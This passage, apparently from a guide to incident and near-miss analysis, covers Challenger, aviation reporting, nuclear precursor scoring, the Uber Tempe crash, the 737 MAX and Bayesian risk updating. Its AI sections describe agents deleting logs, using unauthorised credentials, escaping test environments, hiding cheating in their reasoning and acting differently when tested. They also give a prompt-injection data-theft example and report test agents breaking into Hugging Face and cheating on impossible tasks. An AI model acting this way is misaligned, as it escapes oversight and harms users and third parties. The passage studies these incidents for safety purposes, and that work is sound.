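Damage occurred on every cold flight, but on only 16% of the warmer ones. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used the earlier flights to estimate the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, compared with about 2% if NASA had waited until it was 60°F. The figures are uncertain because the statisticians already knew which joint had failed and had to extrapolate 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch. But NASA had the same flight records before the launch, and waiting for a warmer day would have caused little disruption.

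Even a complete chart might not have reached the people who made the final decision. The commission found that they did not know about the recent O-ring problems or Thiokol's initial written advice against launching below 53°F. In much the same way, NASA later grew used to foam striking the shuttle, until it lost Columbia in 2003.

One precaution against normalisation is to record the original limit beside the current one, noting who relaxed it and why. Comparing the two limits would have shown how far NASA had moved from "no erosion" to "no more erosion than last time".

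### Aviation's reporting system

To notice such patterns, an organisation needs people to report events that harmed nobody, which often means reporting their own mistakes. Pilots in the United States can do this through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA funds it but NASA runs it, so reports do not go straight to the agency that can punish pilots.

In Tamuz's account of the system, pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers report anything they think affected safety, except accidents, crimes and deliberate violations. Analysts, all retired pilots and controllers, decide whether the event matters for safety and whether it needs immediate action. They sometimes call the reporter for more details. They code the important reports and search the database for similar ones. If they find a hazard, they can warn the FAA or publish the case in a newsletter without naming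 people or airlines.

A pilot who may have broken a rule gets limited immunity for filing a report. The FAA can still take action, but it won't suspend the pilot's certificate. The Department of Veterans Affairs instead promised its hospital staff that it would not use safety investigations to punish anyone, except for crimes, acts under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and purposefully unsafe acts. Bagian says staff then filed 30 times as many reports, though he could not prove that the promise was the cause.

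That increase also shows why the number of reports is a risky measure of safety. Suppose near misses at an airline fall from 1,000 a year to 800, while the share that pilots report rises from 10% to 30%. The airline becomes safer, but the number of reports rises from 100 to 240. A fall in reports may likewise mean that safety has got worse. Madsen studied two decades of uncrewed NASA missions and found that people were less likely to report near misses when the agency put less emphasis on safety, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014).

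Immunity also affects which events pilots report. Some send only a brief note about flying at the wrong altitude, apparently to protect themselves from punishment. Others describe dangerous events in detail even though they broke no rule and gain nothing by reporting. The system is good at finding unknown hazards, but it can't measure how common they are.

Removing the airlines' names also means that analysts can't tell an airline its own procedures are causing trouble. American Airlines worked with its pilots' union and the FAA to set up a separate programme that could change the airline's procedures and retrain pilots. NASA's system can only advise. Its analysts had noticed the danger from the Boeing 757's wake but could not order controllers to warn small planes.

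### Scoring precursors at nuclear plants

Reports alone don't show which event came closest to disaster. Since 1979, the NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has estimated this for US nuclear plants. Plants must report certain kinds of failure to the NRC, whose analysts screen the reports and enter the more serious events into the plant's risk model, which consists of event trees and fault trees.

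The analysts set the failure probability of whatever failed to 1. They leave the other safeguards at their usual failure probabilities, or raise those probabilities if the same cause might affect them. They then calculate the chance of *core damage*, in which the reactor's fuel overheats. If the event, such as a loss of outside power, could have started an accident, the result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the chance that an event like this one would end in core damage. If plant staff instead found a safeguard that had been broken for some time, the analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose during that time.

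Even when a safeguard worked, such as a backup generator that started when the power failed, the analysts include the usual chance that it would have failed. This removes much of the effect of luck from the score. The people who rated the project manager in Dillon and Tinsley's study failed to remove luck from their ratings.

In the chemical plant example, if the pump stops and the shutdown fails, only the relief valve is left, so the conditional probability of an accident is 1 in 50, even if the valve then opens and prevents one. An inspector might instead find that the shutdown had been broken for a year in which the pump never stopped. The pump had a 1-in-10 chance of stopping that year and the valve a 1-in-50 chance of failing, so the chance of an accident was 1 in 500, compared with the usual 1 in 50,000. The company should worry about this discovery even though there was no event.

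The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. The National Academy of Engineering committee gives an example of a simpler threshold, which is the complete failure of one safety system or the partial failure of two. This threshold needs no calculation, but it treats the failure of a system with five backups the same as the failure of a system with none.

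In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the site of an important near miss in 1977, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the water, and it was not designed to withstand the reactor's pressure.

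Staff had seen signs of the leak for years. They had repeatedly cleaned boric acid off equipment and replaced air filters clogged with rust. In 2001 the NRC asked plants of this type to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year, but it allowed Davis-Besse to keep running until mid-February.

To score the event, the analysts had to estimate the chance that the lid or a nozzle would give way and the chance that emergency cooling would then fail. Other faults at Davis-Besse made a cooling failure more likely, because debris from a break could have clogged the intake to the emergency pumps or damaged the pumps. The NRC estimated that together these conditions had raised the chance of core damage over a year by about 6 in 1,000. For example, a 20% chance of a break and a 3% chance that cooling would then fail would give the same result.

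That score is six times the threshold for a significant precursor, although nobody was hurt. The score depends on judgement, because there was little data on how long such a thin lining would last. The NRC did not publish even a preliminary score until September 2004. The programme is therefore more useful for comparing events and setting priorities than for deciding whether to shut down a reactor immediately.

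### What an AI developer would need

An AI company could copy much of this for its agents. It would first need a list of *triggers*, events that open an investigation before anyone has decided whether they matter. Triggers might include an agent editing its own logs, using a password nobody gave it, or connecting to a computer outside its test environment. Software can detect many such events, so the company would depend less than an airline on people's willingness to report. But software may miss events nobody anticipated, and the National Academy of Engineering committee thought even strict reporting systems may need a way to submit unexpected ones. An engineer who sees something odd should be able to report it without showing that it fits the list.

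Trigger counts have the same weakness as counts of pilots' reports. They rise if the company runs more agents or installs a better monitor. Dividing the count by the number of runs corrects for running more agents, and recording when the monitor changed helps account for better detection.

The company would also need severity levels. If it based them on harm, almost every near miss would get the lowest level. It could instead base them on how many safeguards were left, as in this example.

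| Level | What was left | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two or more safeguards | An agent tries to delete its logs, but file permissions stop it | Record it and review it weekly |
| 2 | One safeguard | The agent deletes the logs, but a backup survives | Investigate within a day |
| 3 | Only luck | The agent deletes the only copy, which nobody turns out to need | Stop the run |
| 4 | Nothing, and serious harm followed | The missing logs hide a theft of customers' data | Stop all similar runs |

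The run stops at both level 3 and level 4, because the agent took the same action in each case and the outcomes differed only by luck. The company should count two safeguards as one if the same failure could defeat both. For example, if the agent and the monitor are copies of one model, they may overlook the same problem.

Each investigation needs an owner, preferably someone outside the team that wants the run to finish. Otherwise staff may fix the immediate problem and move on. Tamuz describes hospital pharmacists who caught doctors' prescribing errors and phoned the doctors to clarify the orders. The pharmacists recorded the errors, but the pharmacy never shared the records with the trainee doctors or their teachers, so the hospital may have missed a chance to prevent more errors. An engineer who restarts a misbehaving agent with a better prompt can likewise fix the immediate problem without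 passing on what went wrong.

Finally, someone on duty needs the authority to stop a run without asking the team running it. Thiokol's engineers could object to the Challenger launch but could not prevent it, and in practice they had to prove it was unsafe. A company can avoid this by deciding in advance that a level 3 event stops the run and that whoever wants to restart it must explain what has changed. Some stops will be false alarms. If most are, the company can adjust the triggers afterwards, but it shouldn't do so during an argument about a particular run.

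But the company could not copy the NRC's calculation, because there is no agreed model of how an AI accident would unfold. Suppose three more things would have to go wrong before the deletion of some logs led to a catastrophe, and experts put the chance of each at anywhere from 1% to 30%. Multiplying the three gives a probability of catastrophe between 1 in a million and 27 in 1,000. The event could therefore be anything from barely a precursor by the NRC's standards to well over four times as serious as the hole at Davis-Besse.

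AI systems also change faster than reactors. A pump's failure record remains useful for decades, but a company may replace a model within months, and the new one may fail in different ways. A score that takes two years to produce would be little use to a company such as OpenAI, which had a series of warnings from its agents in May and June 2026 alone.

Unlike a nuclear plant, an AI company can repeat the near miss. It can restore the agent to the moment before it deleted the logs, place it in a sealed copy of the same environment, and run it 1,000 times with the remaining safeguards switched off. If the agent does something worse in 40 of those runs, the company can estimate the chance of that next step at 4%, based on evidence instead of expert opinion. If it never does, the true rate in those conditions is probably below 0.3%. The agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being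 tested, so the company should be more suspicious of a low rate than a high one.

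## Investigating an incident

After a serious incident, an organisation has to find out what happened before it can decide which hazards deserve more attention. Investigators usually preserve the evidence first, then build a timeline, reconstruct what people knew at each point, look for causes and write recommendations. The order matters because an investigator who has already settled on a cause may save only the records that bear on it.

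A car crash in Tempe, Arizona, illustrates each step. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB took 20 months to produce the official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

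### Evidence and the timeline

Some evidence disappears within hours. Volvo's built-in recorders kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. Uber's rules required a drug test after a crash, but the supervisor who came to the scene never asked the operator to take one. A police specialist examined her and found no grounds for a blood test, a judgement that nobody can check now.

Good records also let investigators check what people tell them. The operator said her personal phone had been in her bag, and that just before the crash she was using the tablet that displayed the car's route. But streaming records showed that her phone had played a television programme throughout the trip, and the tablet had logged no input from her for 19 minutes. Investigators also compared Uber's data with data from Volvo's recorders, so they did not have to rely entirely on the company they were investigating.

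From these sources they could reconstruct the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Still looking down |
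| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The operator may have had less time to react than the 5.6 seconds the table suggests. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was at the end of a bend, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. The NTSB concluded that even an attentive driver might not have noticed the pedestrian until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact, which would have left 1.9 seconds to start braking hard. Video from the car can make the available time seem too short, because it shows the pedestrian only in the last two seconds and makes the road look darker than it was. When police recreated the scene at the same time of night, the officer driving could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

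Investigators also have to establish what managers knew before the crash. In the preceding year, Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones. It rarely checked the video from inside its cars, and usually did so only after someone reported a problem. Managers therefore knew that some operators used phones at the wheel, but not how many.

### Looking for causes

The simplest method is to keep asking "why", a technique Toyota popularised in its factories. The car hit the pedestrian because the operator didn't brake. She didn't brake because she was looking at her phone, and she was looking at it because she was watching a programme, against company rules. The questions end with one person, so discipline looks like the obvious remedy, as it did to the FAA's inspector after Eastern's oil leaks.

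Another team could start from the fact that the software didn't brake. That team would find that the software failed to predict the pedestrian's path because it discarded the record of her movements each time it reclassified her. The software also didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk unless it had recognised them as pedestrians. Both teams would have used the method correctly. Asking "why" takes little effort and is often good enough for a simple failure, but the first answer largely determines the last. *Root cause analysis* is a general name for methods that look for underlying causes. Careful versions follow several lines of questions, although the name leads people to expect a single root.

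A fault tree is more useful when several safeguards had to fail for the incident to happen. Volvo had equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with the braking system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The operator looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving, so if the software failed at a random moment, there was about a one-in-three chance that she wasn't watching. If Volvo's system had been on and would have failed in 3 cases out of 20, the chance of both safeguards failing would have been about 5%. Halving the time operators spent looking down, with the brakes still off, would have reduced the chance from 34% to 17%, so switching the brakes back on looks much more valuable. These estimates are rough,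 because the simulation assumed perfect sensors and a short glance down would not always matter, but the difference is large enough that some error wouldn't change the conclusion. A fault tree would not show why Uber had switched the brakes off, and like an event tree, it covers only the failures that someone thought to list.

Aviation investigators often use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list its four levels as unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. In the Tempe crash, the unsafe act was the operator looking at a phone. One precondition was *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine closely because it rarely fails. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators, and the company had no dedicated safety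 manager. Because HFACS uses the same categories each time, an organisation can count how often poor supervision appears across a hundred incidents. But categorising a cause doesn't explain it, and because HFACS was built around human error, it has no obvious category for software that misclassifies a pedestrian.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *CAST*, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. Investigators using it map everyone and everything that was supposed to control the hazard, from physical parts such as brakes up to the regulator. For each, they ask what it was responsible for, how it fell short, and why the people involved thought their actions were reasonable at the time.

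Uber had a reason for each of its decisions. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking because Volvo's radar and its own used the same frequencies and might interfere. It made its software wait a second before emergency braking because false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres. About five months before the crash, it stopped putting a second employee in each car, because a new tablet had made note-taking easier and using one person per car let it run more cars. All three decisions left more to the operator, and nobody had the full-time job of considering their combined effect. Outside the company, Arizona did not require an application to test a car with someone inside, and the federal regulator's safety self-assessments were voluntary.

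The method an investigator chooses therefore affects which hazard gains priority.

| Method | Hazard that gains priority | Likely first measure |
|---|---|---|
| Asking "why", starting with the operator | Phone use at the wheel | Discipline |
| Asking "why", starting with the software | Pedestrians the software misclassifies | Keep the record of each object's movements |
| Fault tree | Too few safeguards behind the software | Switch Volvo's braking back on |
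| HFACS | Inattention that supervisors miss | An alarm when the operator looks away |
| CAST | Decisions that together leave one person as the last safeguard | A safety department that reviews changes |

Uber had adopted some form of all these measures by the time the NTSB reported. It changed the frequency of its own radar so that both radar systems could work together. A company with less money would have had to choose among the measures, and choosing only those in the first two rows would have left the operator as the only backup to the software.

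The NTSB's conclusions combined the two readings. Its three members voted unanimously that the "probable cause" was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and safety culture as contributing factors. Its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, found this division surprising because the NTSB had accepted that people are bad at monitoring automation. Anyone who read only the probable cause would get the wrong priority, because the recommendations are closer to the systemic reading. All six went to Uber, Arizona, the federal regulator or an association of state vehicle agencies, and none called for disciplining operators.

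CAST takes time, and it can produce a long list of failings without showing which matter most. A finding such as "inadequate safety culture" is also hard to test, because investigators who look hard enough after a death will find something wrong at almost any company. To help set priorities, a recommendation has to name who should act and what they should do. If the danger continues, it should reach them before the final report. The NTSB told Uber about problems during the investigation, and Uber had made changes by the time it resumed road tests, 11 months before the report came out.

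### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had students read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some were not told how it ended, and rated the chance of a British victory at about one in three. Others were told that the British had won, and put it at more than half, although they were supposed to judge only from the account. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but knowing it still influenced them.

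*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, whereas hindsight bias affects how predictable the result seems. In a 1988 paper, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decided to perform a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died, even though the doctor had the same information in both cases. When asked, the students tended to agree that the outcome should not count, but it influenced their ratings anyway. Telling investigators to be fair is therefore unlikely to prevent outcome bias.

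One precaution is to assemble the information a manager had on the day of the decision, including warnings about problems that never occurred. Another is to give the file to reviewers who don't know the outcome. That is almost impossible after a famous accident, but it can work for an internal near miss. Fischhoff and Paul Slovic later found that people showed less hindsight bias if they first explained how the opposite result could have happened, though some bias remained.

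Reviewers can guard against outcome bias by applying the same standard to the days when nothing happened as to the day of the incident. Uber ran cars with one operator for about five months before the crash. If that was a bad decision on 18 March, the day of the crash, it was just as bad the day before, and the company should be able to explain why from what it knew then.

Investigators can also overcorrect and treat everything as unforeseeable. Uber had evidently foreseen that people would cross away from crosswalks, because before the fatal crash, it had trained its operators to expect this. Operators also told the NTSB that they often saw people do so on test drives.

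### Blame and candour

The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The main argument for separating investigation from blame is that investigators need information from people who could get into trouble for providing it. Only Uber's managers could fully explain why they removed the second employee, and they would have had less reason to be frank with a prosecutor. The Department of Veterans Affairs' promise not to punish staff relied on the same idea.

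Uber's rules discouraged operators from being candid. The company encouraged them to report themselves and one another, but they could be fired for using a phone while driving. No colleague ever reported the operator in the Tempe crash. After Uber removed the second employee from its cars, no colleague sat beside her to see whether she was using a phone.

There are good arguments for assigning blame after an accident. Punishment may deter recklessness, and watching television while responsible for a moving car is hard to describe as an honest mistake. The victim's family may reasonably want someone to answer for the death. Attributing an accident to systems and culture can also protect executives, since no particular person is responsible for a culture. In Tempe, keeping the safety investigation separate from blame did not prevent blame, which fell on the person with the least power over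 the system. Prosecutors said in March 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

A workable compromise is to run the safety investigation separately from any disciplinary or legal one, with different staff, and to announce in advance which acts the promise of protection does not cover. When deciding whether to punish someone, an organisation can consider whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same thing, a test popularised by the psychologist James Reason. Uber had already caught 18 operators using phones, even though it rarely checked. That doesn't excuse any of them, but it suggests that replacing one operator would have done little to reduce the hazard.

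AI companies could come to blame incidents on the model misbehaving, much as other high-hazard industries have blamed operator error. A promise of immunity might make engineers more candid about having given an agent its permissions or dismissed an alert, but it won't make the agent more candid.

### Evidence for incidents with AI agents

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three types. *System factors* come from how the developer trained and set up the agent. *Contextual factors* are the task, the tools and the information the agent had. *Cognitive errors* are mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted.

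Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a customer's private data to a stranger. The agent's cognitive error was to treat text on a web page as a command from its user. The malicious page was a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter what the agent read was a system factor. The developer could train the agent differently, block the site or build a better filter. As in Tempe, investigators who stopped at the first explanation would miss some of these options.

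To tell which factors mattered, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have three kinds of record:

- activity logs, including the user's request, the agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works
- documentation of the system and access to it, including the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools
- information about the tools, such as what the agent had permission to do with them and whether they were working properly

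Public incident databases usually lack such records, because reporting is voluntary and the records can be sensitive.

Investigators should treat a chain of thought about as cautiously as a witness statement. Ezell and colleagues cite research that found penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide it. Investigators can compare the reasoning with the logged actions, much as the NTSB compared the operator's account with her phone records. The logs also need protection from the agent. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argued that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as security-critical infrastructure.

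Sidhu and colleagues would add records of the organisation's decisions, such as which safeguards it assumed would work and who approved a change. They note that when agents work together, their memory systems may not let anyone trace which agent started which action, and that logs containing users' data raise privacy concerns. Developers should also keep the exact version of the model so that investigators can rerun the incident.

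In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR then called for deeper investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. Investigators would establish what the agents did and how their reasoning developed, try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

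### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry that followed was much smaller. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they took no payment from OpenAI. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate about the incident, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover.

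The report would have been a good deal weaker if the investigators had stopped after the two days OpenAI originally planned. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they expanded and revised the report substantially after each return visit. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way would make participation look more common than it was. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, some overlapping with the first set, from a broader search for agents that had communicated with one another. To check the coverage, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

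Three people could not read the transcripts in six days, because each often ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators relied on AI agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7% contained some false entries, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious.

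The scope had a larger effect on what anyone could learn about priorities. The seven questions covered which models were involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, whether they concealed anything or worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators found that this contextual factor had contributed, because many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and its planned remedies. A reader could therefore conclude that developers should be more careful with impossible tasks, but could not tell whether changing the training would do more good.

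Limited access made it harder still to find the cause. The investigators could not run the main model involved, an unreleased research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not run it either. The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some details about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say they have disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions, but the details about training are the kind of evidence that METR had wanted for finding root causes.

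OpenAI's own investigation covered a longer period. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents. In the report, OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Whether staff should have acted on them at the time depends partly on how many similar signals had been false alarms.

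Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent, and credit OpenAI's staff with answering questions and providing data while still conducting their own investigation. The public learned more than it otherwise would have. But OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigation covered and what the investigators could publish, whereas Uber had no such power over the NTSB. Some proposals would make independent investigations mandatory. Until one is adopted, a developer can agree terms with an outside investigator before an incident happens, including a promise to preserve the models involved and to let the investigator cover earlier dates if the evidence points to them.

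## Calculating how far one incident should move a risk estimate

An investigation can show why an accident happened, but not how often to expect another. To estimate that, an organisation has to combine the accident with what it knew beforehand. Analysts will usually overreact if they throw out their earlier work after one accident, and they won't react at all if they trust that work completely.

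*Bayesian updating* is a method for calculating how far a new event should move a risk estimate. An analyst lists the possible explanations, gives each a probability, and works out how likely the event would be if each were true. Explanations that made the event more likely then gain probability at the expense of the others. The earlier example of the engineer and the manager, who disagreed about the chance of an accident, used this method.

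### When the analysis allowed for the accident

Suppose analysts expect one core meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. One way to decide how much weight to give this estimate is to treat it as past experience, for example as 0.5 meltdowns in 5,000 reactor-years. If the reactors then run for 5,000 reactor-years and have one meltdown, the combined total is 1.5 meltdowns in 10,000 reactor-years, so the estimated rate rises only from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000.

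If the analysts had better grounds for their original estimate, they might give it the same weight as a record of 5 accidents in 50,000 reactor-years. The same accident would then raise the rate to only about 1.1 per 10,000. The size of the change also depends on how long the reactors had operated. With the original weighting, an accident after just 50 reactor-years would have raised the rate to about 3 per 10,000. If the 5,000 reactor-years had passed without an accident, the estimate would have halved. An organisation that raises its estimates after accidents therefore has to lower them after periods without accidents, or they will only rise.

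### When the analysis may have missed something

That calculation assumes the analysts knew what kinds of accident could happen and were unsure only about how often they would. But an accident can also be a sign that the analysts left something out.

Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of a model in which a plant has one accident in 100,000 years. The other 10% allows for an overlooked cause that would lead to one accident in 100 years. The plant then has an accident in its first year. The chance of that was 1 in 100,000 if the model was right and 1 in 100 if there was an overlooked cause. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives 0.9 × 0.00001 = 0.000009 for the model and 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 for the overlooked cause. The second number is about 99% of the total, so the overlooked cause is now about 99% likely. The expected accident rate, averaged over both possibilities, rises roughly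 tenfold, from about one accident in 1,000 years to about one in 100.

The analyst was 90% sure that the rate was 1 in 100,000, yet the expected rate was already 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that expected rate came from the 10% chance that the lower figure was wrong. A risk register that gave only the model's result would have understated the analyst's own estimate about a hundredfold.

How far the estimate moves depends on how far the analyst trusted the model.

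| Chance of an overlooked cause, before the accident | Expected rate before | Expected rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 200 years | 1 in 100 years | 2-fold |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 100 years | 10-fold |
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 200 years | 250-fold |
| None | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years | None |

This accident should change an analyst's estimate much more if they had almost ruled out an overlooked cause than if they had doubted the model from the start. But if they had given that possibility zero probability, neither this accident nor ten more like it would change their estimate.

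The investigation helps to show which calculation applies. If the accident followed a path already on the event tree, and the failures were about as likely as the analysts had assumed, the estimate should move as it did in the first example. If the path was missing from the tree, the second example is closer. Once investigators have found the cause, the company can remove it, which should bring the rate back down. The estimate shouldn't return to 1 in 100,000, though, because analysts who overlooked one cause may have overlooked others.

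### Nuclear estimates after Fukushima

After Fukushima, analysts still disagreed widely about how often nuclear accidents happen. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) reports that, for a fleet of 400 reactors, past accidents suggested a major accident every 25 years, while safety assessments suggested one every 2,500 years.

Bad luck is a poor explanation for the gap. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) counts 10 core meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 1,450. If the true rate had been one per 10,000, the chance of 10 or more would have been about 3 in a million. However, half of the meltdowns happened before 1970, when there were few reactors and their designs were early, so the historical average probably overstates the risk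 from modern reactors.

Another part of the gap comes from accidents that the assessments left out. Lévêque (2013) points out in *The risk of a major nuclear accident* that assessments generally assumed a plant would regain power within 24 hours. At Fukushima, the earthquake knocked out the regional grid and the tsunami flooded the backup generators, leaving the plant without power for 11 days. This long outage was much like the overlooked cause in the second example.

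Lévêque recommends combining the assessments with the accident record, using the method of the first example. He treats experts' estimates from the 1990s as equivalent to observing 1.6 accidents in 25,000 reactor-years, then adds the record of 11 meltdowns in 14,000 reactor-years. The result is about one meltdown per 3,100 reactor-years, compared with one per 15,000 from the experts alone and one per 1,300 from the record alone. He acknowledges that this calculation ignores improvements in safety.

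To find out how much Fukushima itself should change the estimate, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque applied four methods to the same list of meltdowns.

| Method | Meltdowns per reactor-year before Fukushima | After Fukushima | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all years equally | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% |
| Combine the count with a safety assessment | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% |
| Assume a steady trend in safety | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3-fold |
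| Give recent years more weight | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 44-fold |

The first two methods treat every reactor since the 1950s as equally safe, so one more accident barely changes a long record. Under the third, reactors have become safer over time, which makes a meltdown in 2011 more surprising. The fourth reduces the weight of old accidents every year. An accident ten years ago counts for about 13% as much as one today, so Fukushima dominates the result. The abstract describes the fourth method's increase as tenfold, but the rates in the paper give 44-fold.

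Giving old accidents less weight is easier to justify for reactors than giving old floods less weight was for the homeowners who let their insurance lapse, because reactors and the rules for running them change much more over a few decades than a flood plain does. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also argue that a large increase is realistic because Fukushima exposed weaknesses that other plants may share, such as outdated estimates of natural hazards and regulators too close to the industry. Still, a rate of 1 in 510 would mean nearly one meltdown a year among the world's 433 reactors. None melted down in the following decade, so that estimate was probably much too high.

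Analysts also disagree about which events to count. Counting only disasters that released large amounts of radioactive material leaves two, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is too few for reliable statistics. One broader list has 67 accidents, but many of them provide little evidence about the chance of a meltdown.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque count Fukushima as one accident, whereas the campaign group WISE International counts it as three, one for each reactor that melted down. Two French critics of nuclear power also counted three in a 2011 newspaper article, which put the chance of a major accident in Europe within 30 years at over 100%. They had mistaken the expected number of accidents, 1.29, for a probability. Lévêque calculates from their data that the chance of at least one accident is 72%, which would fall below 50% if Fukushima were counted once. Because one tsunami caused all three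 meltdowns, it makes more sense to count Fukushima once when estimating how often disasters will happen, but three times when estimating how many reactors will be lost.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia, killing everyone aboard. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's MCAS software to push the nose down. Eight days later the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. The agency's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the crash, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

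On 3 December the FAA estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged. Assuming that 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly if MCAS activated by mistake, it forecast 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA must issue at least a directive when a forecast exceeds 0.02 crashes. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software, and expected a fix by July 2019. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed, in Ethiopia, again killing everyone aboard.

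The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) called the decision to keep the 737 MAX flying a gamble with the public's safety and described the forecast as one fatal crash every two years. But that rate is an average over about 30 years for a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, most of which Boeing had not yet built. The FAA's decision covered a few hundred aircraft over about eight months.

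If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, the total is 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,400 aircraft-years. By this rough calculation, 400 aircraft flying for eight months, or 267 aircraft-years, would have about a 3% chance of a crash before the fix. The chance would be somewhat higher if some of the 4,800 flew for less than 30 years. Three percent is a very high risk for an airliner, but it may help explain why officials thought they had time.

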